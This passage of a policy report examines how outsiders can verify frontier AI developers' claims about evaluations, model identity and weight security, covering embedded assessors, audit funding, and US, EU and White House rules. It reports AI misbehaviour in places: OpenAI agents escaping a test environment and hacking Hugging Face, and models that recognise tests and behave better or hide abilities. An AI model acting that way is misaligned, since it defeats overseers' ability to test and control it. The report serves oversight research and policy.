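or 2.4 percentage points. If the report is right, the assessor should expect about 6 failures and would rarely see more than 10. A reasonable rule is to dispute the report if there are 11 or more.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 200 requests | Chance of 11 or more |
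|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | 4% |
| 4% | 8 | 18% |
| 8% | 16 | 93% |

The re-run will therefore usually expose a developer whose true rate is 8%, but it will miss a true rate of 4% about four times out of five. To catch it four times out of five, the assessor would need around 2,000 requests. A third more harmful answers than reported could matter a great deal in a service with millions of users, so assessors shouldn't rely on a re-run of 200 requests to rule out small differences.

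The calculation treats the reported 3% as exact. If the developer also used 200 requests, its figure is uncertain too, and the margin for the difference between the two results rises to 3.3 points. The 200 requests must also differ from one another. Asking 20 questions ten times each gives much less information, because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again.

Re-running an evaluation with the original questions tests whether the developer reported its run correctly, but it can't show whether the model learned the answers in training, because the model would do just as well the second time. New questions of the same kind can show this, although a lower score might only mean that the new questions are harder.

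### Which model is answering

An outsider usually has to repeat the test through the developer's public service, without knowing which model is behind it. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of detecting a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and most of them failed against small changes:

- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model.
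- Models asked to identify themselves usually named their family and maker, but couldn't reliably give their size.
- A statistical comparison of the answers stopped working when the provider substituted the model for only a fifth of requests.
- Benchmark scores hardly moved. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on a knowledge test, and its compressed version 77.8%.

Checking for identical answers doesn't work either, because differences in hardware and software are enough to change a word even when the service is honest. With random token sampling turned off, Cai and colleagues' own copies of two models still never exactly reproduced the output of commercial services across 100 requests.

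The probabilities that a model assigns to each token are more revealing, but many services don't show them in full. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the text. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, and counts the extreme cases. Changing the settings makes all the answers more or less surprising together, but a substitute model produces individual answers that stay surprising under any settings. The evaluation covered 143,955 responses, with 26 honest services and six substitute models.

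All the stronger methods require the auditor to have a copy of the claimed model. That is easy for open models like Llama, but outsiders don't have the weights of GPT or Claude. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses this more common situation using only the reasoning summaries that some services display.

A provider that recognises the auditor's questions can defeat any of these tests by answering them with the genuine model and all other requests with the substitute. In a safety test, a developer could give known evaluators a more cautious model than its customers get. Evaluators can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and unpublished questions. An evaluator working inside the company could instead hash the weights on the machines that serve customers and compare the result with the hash in the run record.

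### When the run was faithful but the result misleads

Suppose all five assertions are true: the developer ran the stated test on the stated model, disclosed every run and released the same weights. The 3% may still be a poor guide to the danger if, for example, all the requests were in English or the grader mistook vague answers for refusals. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* reports a pilot study in which AI judges changed some of their scores when they were no longer blind. An attestation would show which judge the evaluator used, but not whether that judge graded fairly. Scher and Thiergart expect that many important properties of models may remain hard to verify even after engineers solve the problems of security and model identity, because the science of evaluation is still young.

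Mutual secrecy makes a bad test harder to notice, because neither the developer nor the public can see the questions. The evaluator could show the questions to a second expert beforehand and publish them once it stops using them. A hash published before the test would prove that the questions hadn't changed.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or hide an ability. The weights and their hash are the same whether or not the model does this, so none of the four methods can detect it from the record of the run. A TEE may make the problem worse, because the lack of internet access gives an agent a clue that its work isn't real. A developer could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues think FlexHEG might be able to verify that no such training took place, but that this would be very difficult without exposing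 private details of the training.

An evaluator can look for some of this behaviour by disguising the test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 3% of the original requests, as the developer reported, but to 8% of the same requests when they are rewritten to look like ordinary work. The developer reported its run correctly, but customers should expect a rate closer to 8%.

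## Who assesses, what they may see and who pays them

Anyone with a customer account can submit a disguised test question, but assessors need the developer's permission to hide a decoy among the model weights or compare the key server's records with the access log. The developer therefore has a say in who checks its claims, what they can examine and, in many cases, what they can publish.

### Four levels of assurance

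Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much an audit's conclusions depend on the developer's word. The last column of the table applies these levels to an example that is not theirs, the claim that no person acting alone can copy the weights.

| Level | Access and scope | What the auditor takes on trust | What an auditor might do about the weights |
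|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mainly about one system | Much of what the company provides | Read the description of the approval system and question the people who run it |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company states | Inspect accounts and exceptions, and try to copy a decoy |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Repeat the tests at every site, with the auditor's own software collecting the evidence |
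| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out deception that would matter to the result | Nothing that a dishonest company could exploit | Do all this in a way that would work even if managers were hiding a copy |

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level that any audit of an AI company had reached. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of the most capable systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the few leading developers. The level describes the audit, not the company's security, so an AAL-2 audit could find that the security is very poor.

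Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For model weights, an auditor would have to rule out unlisted copies and unlogged reads, which can't be done by searching or checking logs. The organisational problem is finding enough auditors to examine a whole company, and companies willing to let them. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research and early pilots.

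They also want each finding to come with the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. If a developer replaced its access software in May, an April finding about two-person approval would no longer count until someone repeated the test.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if developers bought or hosted more audits. But the scale doesn't rate their work highly, since it puts the best existing assessments at the lowest level.

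### Assessors inside the company

Most outside assessors have tested models through an online interface, which doesn't show them who can read the weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. If a setting looks odd, they can ask the engineer who chose it and follow up the same day. Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, because the sensitive files stay on the developer's premises.

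METR carried out the first embedded assessment at an AI company in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The test covered only some of the monitoring and security systems around those agents, so it provides little evidence about the rest of Anthropic's security.

The next one followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the software company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days spent at OpenAI's offices trying to understand what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

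OpenAI asked for the investigation and set its limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators were to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, while OpenAI's own report also covered earlier and later events. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

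The lack of infrastructure data would be a serious problem for anyone checking whether an access log was complete. The investigators still produced a 91-page analysis. The three of them had six days, or at most 18 working days in total, so they had to be selective about what they read.

This investigation was separate from METR and Redwood Research's three-week test of OpenAI's agent monitoring. METR published the results of that test on 22 October, according to its *Updates*.

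Charnock and colleagues see such short visits as a start. They recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. Assessors should see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body.

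They also list the option of unannounced assessments, at a time the evaluator chooses. These would be very useful for checking security claims, because a developer that knows the date of a test can tidy up beforehand. An assessor who is always in the building can hide a decoy on any working day.

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to start by examining how internal AI agents are monitored, how those agents are restricted, and whether models behave as intended. The restrictions overlap with weight custody, since an agent that can read the weights is one of the "persons" a custody claim has to cover. But Charnock and colleagues leave weight protection in general for a later stage.

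### The arrangements of late 2026

Anthropic announced a much larger arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. If all six work there full time, they can do as much work in two and a half days as went into the March pilot.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they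 really matter.

METR's team has the highest of three tiers of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes all three:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require certain redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as tier 2 |

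The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is in tier 1 and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports what each will do:

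| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find faults |

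Depending on the task, assessors can talk to the engineers and see source code, training data, monitoring systems, internal documents and unfinished versions of models. OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under a White House accord.

None of the tasks described for either company covers weight custody or access logs, and METR's list of its publications, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no assessment devoted to either subject. Evaluation pipelines get somewhat more attention. Transluce may discover that OpenAI's tests miss an important kind of behaviour, but that wouldn't show whether OpenAI reported its results correctly. Apollo will see records of flagged behaviour and interventions, but these don't show who read the model's weights.

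METR's position at Anthropic is the most promising for security claims, because METR may publish its views on the company's practices as well as on risks and incidents. An embedded team could ask to see the inventory of weights or the key server's records. Its access to them would depend partly on what Anthropic's own risk teams can see.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, arguing that an audit team has to match the development team role for role. By that standard, checking how a developer safeguards its model weights would take specialists in encryption keys, chip firmware and data centre security. The assessors OpenAI has chosen, however, are mostly known for studying how models behave.

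### The assessor as a security risk

Six assessors with company laptops are six more people whom a thief could bribe, deceive or impersonate, so any list of people who can access the model weights has to include them.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped these risks for RUSI, a British defence think tank, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They consulted 39 experts, mainly in three workshops, and rated how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. "Medium" means it clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes only a little. The table shows some of their ratings.

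| What the assessor can do | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model questions | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Read the weights and other internals | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Change the model | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| See training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
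| See evaluation data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Even an assessor who can only ask the model questions poses some risk, since someone could use many of its answers to train an imitation. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor.

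The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. Some of the blanks in the matrix are also hard to understand. For example, it has no rating for a former assessor who can still read the weights a month after leaving, which would surely be a serious risk.

The matrix shows that developers have less reason to refuse a custody assessment than one might expect. An assessor who studies a model's inner workings may have to read the weights, but an assessor who checks how the weights are protected can do most of the job with decoys, access settings and logs. The main danger in a custody assessment is that someone steals the assessor's credentials or learns from the assessor's notes where the defences are weak.

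Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual measures for each risk. The developer can guard against theft by having assessors work in an environment from which they can't export anything, and by recording their sessions. It can guard against stolen credentials by requiring physical security keys and checking the assessor's own security before granting access. Credentials should expire automatically when the work ends. The developer is responsible for all the technical measures, the developer and assessor share nearly all the procedural and contractual ones, and the assessor is solely responsible for none.

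Recording every session can undermine tests that depend on surprise. If the security team can watch an assessor hide a decoy or choose which servers to sample, it knows what to fix. One solution is to have someone outside that team hold the recordings until the test is over.

Attackers have already targeted at least one assessor, METR. Early in 2026, someone stole a key that METR used to send requests to publicly available AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the thieves used it for three weeks. METR (2026) also describes a sustained attack that began in early May, in which hackers looked for internal data. METR found no evidence in either case that anyone had reached sensitive information, and a security consultant it hired confirmed the findings about the stolen key.

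METR has since tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials and added spending alerts to its keys where possible. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes further controls, such as restricting most services to approved devices and letting researchers see only the test records they are authorised to see. These are also security claims, and an outsider has much the same trouble checking them as checking a developer's. A developer therefore has good reason to ask for a test before handing over a laptop.

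Assessors can also cause harm by running tests in a badly protected environment. OpenAI has described incidents involving its models at two assessors. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access to make its hacking tests realistic. At the security company Irregular, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. Working at the developer's site wouldn't prevent such mistakes, since OpenAI's own agents also escaped from a test environment.

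### Who chooses the assessor, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and NDTV reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. A company could pick assessors who are likely to be lenient, or who specialise in the areas where it is strongest. Even a company acting in good faith can leave gaps. If it wants advice on alignment and invites only alignment researchers, nobody will check its access logs.

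Anthropic says its assessors must hold no shares in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which is funded by donations, comes close to meeting this condition. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators also stated that OpenAI had not paid them.

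Developers do give METR free use of their models. The credits that the thieves used up had come free from a developer and had a commercial value of about $600,000. METR also depends on developers for access. A company that dislikes a report can't cut METR's pay, but it can decline to invite METR back, which would hurt an organisation that mostly assesses these companies.

Donations may not be enough if dozens of developers need regular audits. Usually the audited company pays instead, as with SOC 2 reports, and the allegations against Delve show how that might go wrong. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs.

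Some of the best evidence on whether such reforms work comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements put the true figure at 59%.

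The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some measurements to check the auditors' work. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations.

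This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report, and that companies behave differently when they expect honest reports. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund and how much from the repeated measurements.

Copying the whole system for AI developers would be difficult. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, but few organisations could replace METR, which is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A second inspector can also re-measure a smokestack more easily than a company's security, which may have changed since the first inspection.

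Repeat checks would be the easiest part to adopt. Within a few days of each assessment, a second assessor could redo a random sample of the determination statements, say one in ten. If the first assessor had marked 100 statements "satisfied" without testing any of them, and 20 were false, a second assessor who repeated 10 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false result. Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US public companies. The proposed body could run the repeat checks and withdraw the accreditation of auditors who failed them.

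Working alongside the people one assesses creates a pressure that payment rules don't address. Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks come to see employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the assessors would help, but they would lose some of the familiarity with the company's systems that makes embedded assessments useful. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

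### Who may redact

Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations.

Anthropic's announced terms don't let it veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. SecureBio, in the lowest tier (tier 1), doesn't have this right, so readers can't tell whether an unfavourable finding from a tier 1 review was ever made public.

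Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter. The dispute is sharpest over trade secrets that are relevant to the risk, such as how a model was trained.

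Chiodo's position is hard to sustain for claims about weight security, because some details of an unfixed weakness have to stay secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessor keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues wrote at the start of their report on OpenAI that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

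### Whether employees can talk freely

Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless as none. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

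Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The three warned OpenAI's safety leadership in a letter that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

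OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The statement also refers to a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI says it did not dismiss the researchers for raising safety concerns and has never dismissed anyone for that.

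Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company has since signed a new agreement with METR. The agreement is evidence against that fear, but not against his account of why he lost his job.

Whichever account is right, an OpenAI engineer who knows of an unlogged route to the weights now has a reason to hesitate before telling an assessor. A written rule on what staff may share would reduce the risk, especially if it listed the exceptions, as Anthropic's does. The engineer could then check the list before speaking, and both sides could refer to the same text if the company later objected.

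## What laws and voluntary commitments require to be checked

A developer that invites its own assessors also decides what they examine. A law can take that decision away by specifying the controls a developer must have, the tests an assessor must run, or both. Three US states have passed laws on the most capable models, the European Union has a code of practice, and six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026. The table compares them on four questions.

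| | Who states the control | Who states the assessment procedure | Who carries it out | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The Code sets objectives; the developer sets the goal and may choose other measures | Mostly the developer and its reviewers | The developer, with outside reviewers in some cases | The EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Nobody | Nobody has to | There is no result; the public sees the framework, with redactions |
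| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, "in detail" | Nobody so far | Nobody has to | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The auditor | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | State officials and, with redactions, the public |
| White House accord | Each company | Nobody so far | An internal team and an outside auditor | A committee of the company's board |

The second column is the weakest because none of the five gives an assessor written steps for checking whether a control on model weights works.

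### Three state laws with nearly the same wording

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as built on the same template. The three laws place their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risks.

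AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten items that a developer's framework must describe. One is the developer's approach to securing unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Because this includes internal parties, the description must cover the developer's own staff, whom RAND's SL2 would allow it to leave out. The developer chooses the controls. A framework that requires two people to approve every copy of the weights would satisfy this item, and one that relies on passwords and annual training probably would too.

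The laws define "model weight" but not "unreleased". The natural reading is that weights are unreleased until the developer publishes them for anyone to download, so the weights of models behind paid services are covered. A developer could argue that a model on sale to customers has been released, but a company seems unlikely to argue this about its most valuable files.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes slightly further by requiring a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each item. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. The office could use that power to ask developers how they test their controls. It is less clear that it could order an outside audit, because the additional requirements the law mentions all concern reporting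 and publication.

Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to check the framework. Both require the developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but developers have kept wide discretion over when to use them. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind promising outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promising to use third parties "when available and feasible".

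The laws do penalize false security claims. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about complying with it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. In New York, the penalty can reach $3 million for each violation after the first. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. But the attorney general must first learn of the violation, which, without an audit, probably depends on a whistleblower or an accident.

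In all three laws, unauthorised access to weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group copied a model and sold it to a competitor, the developer would probably not have to report it to the state under this provision. The EU's Code is stricter because it treats the theft of weights as a serious security breach in itself, which the developer must report within five days of learning of it.

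### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law's framework section. The audit therefore covers both whether the developer published the required documents and whether it followed its framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor,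 as the polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the standards for auditing financial statements. Their rules on planning, evidence and professional scepticism would be useful here, but they include no test for whether a single engineer can copy a model. AI developers have no accepted equivalent, so each auditor will have to write its own.

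Two other terms may limit how well the auditor can check the security of model weights. The auditor must have access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. This clearly covers account lists and access logs, but it may not cover permission to try copying a decoy from a live server. The auditor must also have experience of working with experts in the "safety" of frontier models, and a firm could meet that condition without employing anyone who can test an encryption key.

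The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The last two items are valuable because they should show a reader whether the auditor tested the approval system or only read about it. The law sets no threshold for when a deviation is material, so two auditors who find the same unprotected server could reach different conclusions.

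The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Senate's version also let the developer redact, on the same grounds, the copy given to officials. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as signed. In its account, the developer gives the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and redactions are mentioned only for the public copy.

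The Senate's text also requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims", but doesn't specify which format. If each developer picks its own, software will be able to read all the summaries but compare very little of their content.

### The European Code

The EU's Code goes furthest in stating the controls itself. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) covers the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and the European Commission says that providers can rely on the chapter to comply with it. The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*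 (2025).

Each signatory sets a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. An appendix lists objectives for protecting unreleased weights, with a means of achieving each. The signatory keeps a secure internal registry of all the devices and locations that store the weights, so that it can account for every copy. It controls access to those devices and sets up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage, to prevent unauthorised copying. The list also includes encryption and, where appropriate, trusted execution environments. A signatory may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective.

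The Code doesn't supply determination statements for the registry requirement, though an assessor could write them in an afternoon. It also doesn't explain how to look for copies missing from the registry. It calls for regular outside security reviews only where appropriate. Developers send any available reports from these reviews to the AI Office with their own report on the model, as far as confidentiality allows.

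The rule on outside evaluators is firmer, but it covers tests of what a model can do rather than checks on who can copy it. Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations, unless their model is similarly safe to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. These evaluations give outsiders a second result to compare with the developer's.

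A company can write one framework to meet both the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, and METR (2025) published a template that combines their requirements. The Code requires only a "high-level description" of the developer's measures in the framework, so the framework may be too general to test, even when the developer has committed to quite specific measures in the Code's appendix.

### The White House accord

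On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document on frontier AI. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge.

The US AI accord describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method.

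The accord had no dates until the companies met officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed, with SpaceX now in xAI's place:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

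The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. The dates are also in an awkward order, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would presumably test.

The published wording only outlines what those standards will contain. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the controls are to monitor the alignment of models in "critical areas" and ensure that models don't access technical systems "in unexpected ways". The September text adds cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These are all dangers from what a model might do, and neither document, as quoted, mentions theft of the weights, although a model copying itself out would presumably count as unexpected access.

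The published commitments don't include assessment procedures either. The January promise is for "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each company will write its own standards and that these will list controls without tests. The companies have separately agreed to meet and establish shared standards and best practices, which could include assessment procedures. But that work has no deadline, and an auditor hired this month will have to start without it.

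### Keeping a promise and being secure

Most of these checks, where they exist, test whether a developer followed its own documents. An audit of adequacy, which tests whether the protections would stop a given attacker, requires a standard that the developer didn't write.

Suppose a developer's framework contains this promise: "We limit every outgoing connection from the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabit per second, and we review outgoing traffic every quarter." The auditor finds ten connections and confirms by testing that each one is limited as promised. The records show that all four quarterly reviews took place on time. The auditor can therefore sign off that the developer has complied in full.

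A second auditor asks whether a criminal group that had taken over one of those machines could get the model out before anyone noticed. Together, the ten connections could send out a trillion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, in about 4.6 days. The reviews are about 91 days apart, so a theft that began on a random day would finish before the next review about 19 times out of 20. The developer therefore fails the second audit, even though every number in the first auditor's report was correct.

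Conversely, a developer might miss one of the monthly reviews it promised but have hardware that would have blocked the theft anyway. The first auditor would record a deviation, while the second would find little to worry about.

Checking whether developers kept their promises is still worthwhile because it can catch a safeguard that someone forgot to switch on, like the classifiers that didn't run on Anthropic's contractor platforms. An auditor can also finish this kind of check, whereas no one can test a system against every possible attack.

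If a company can be fined for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, it has a reason to remove specific numbers. The vague phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in companies' frameworks, such as "may consider", are hard to violate. A company can also change its framework. The state laws require it to publish a materially modified framework with a justification within 30 days, but none requires a regulator to approve the change.

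The accord has the same weakness in fewer words. Controls that are "operating as intended" may have been intended to do very little.

The EU's Code comes closer to requiring adequate security, because signatories promise "an adequate" level of protection, as quoted by ASIS International, and the Commission can disagree with a company about what that means. The state laws address adequacy less directly, by requiring each developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. A company that wrote "we meet RAND's SL3 controls for all copies of our weights" would commit itself to an outside standard, and an Illinois auditor could then hold it to that commitment. A developer could commit to NIST's planned overlay for AI developers in the same way. But a developer can also describe its approach to standards without adopting one for the weights.

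### Who should write the procedures

The argument for leaving procedures to the auditors is that the technology changes quickly. The National Law Review argues that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, makes a similar point about policy in general, that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work. It supports letting companies design their own practices while public bodies verify the results.

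Developers' systems differ, so a test written for a company that keeps its model weights in one building may be useless for one with copies at three cloud providers. Developers can also prepare more easily for a published checklist than for an auditor who can invent a new test each year.

These are good arguments against putting detailed steps in a statute, but weaker ones against having any common procedure, because in Illinois the developer will choose the auditor. A firm that only reads policies will be cheaper and less likely to find problems than one that tries to steal a decoy. Cooley, which advises AI companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A developer that takes this warning seriously has a legal reason to prefer the firm that is less likely to find problems.

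Without a written procedure, it is also hard to say that an auditor did a bad job. The accountants who inspect SOC 2 audits can hold an audit firm to their profession's standards, but a state official reading the first Illinois reports will have no such standard for tests of model weight security.

A short mandatory minimum would probably work better, kept outside the statute so that a standards body can revise it every few months. For model weights, it could require the auditor to attempt any action that the developer says its systems block, to look for copies without relying on the developer's list, and to report the method used for each statement. The auditor would still choose which tools to use, which machines to test and when to test them. This would cost more than reading documents, and a small firm might not be able to do it.

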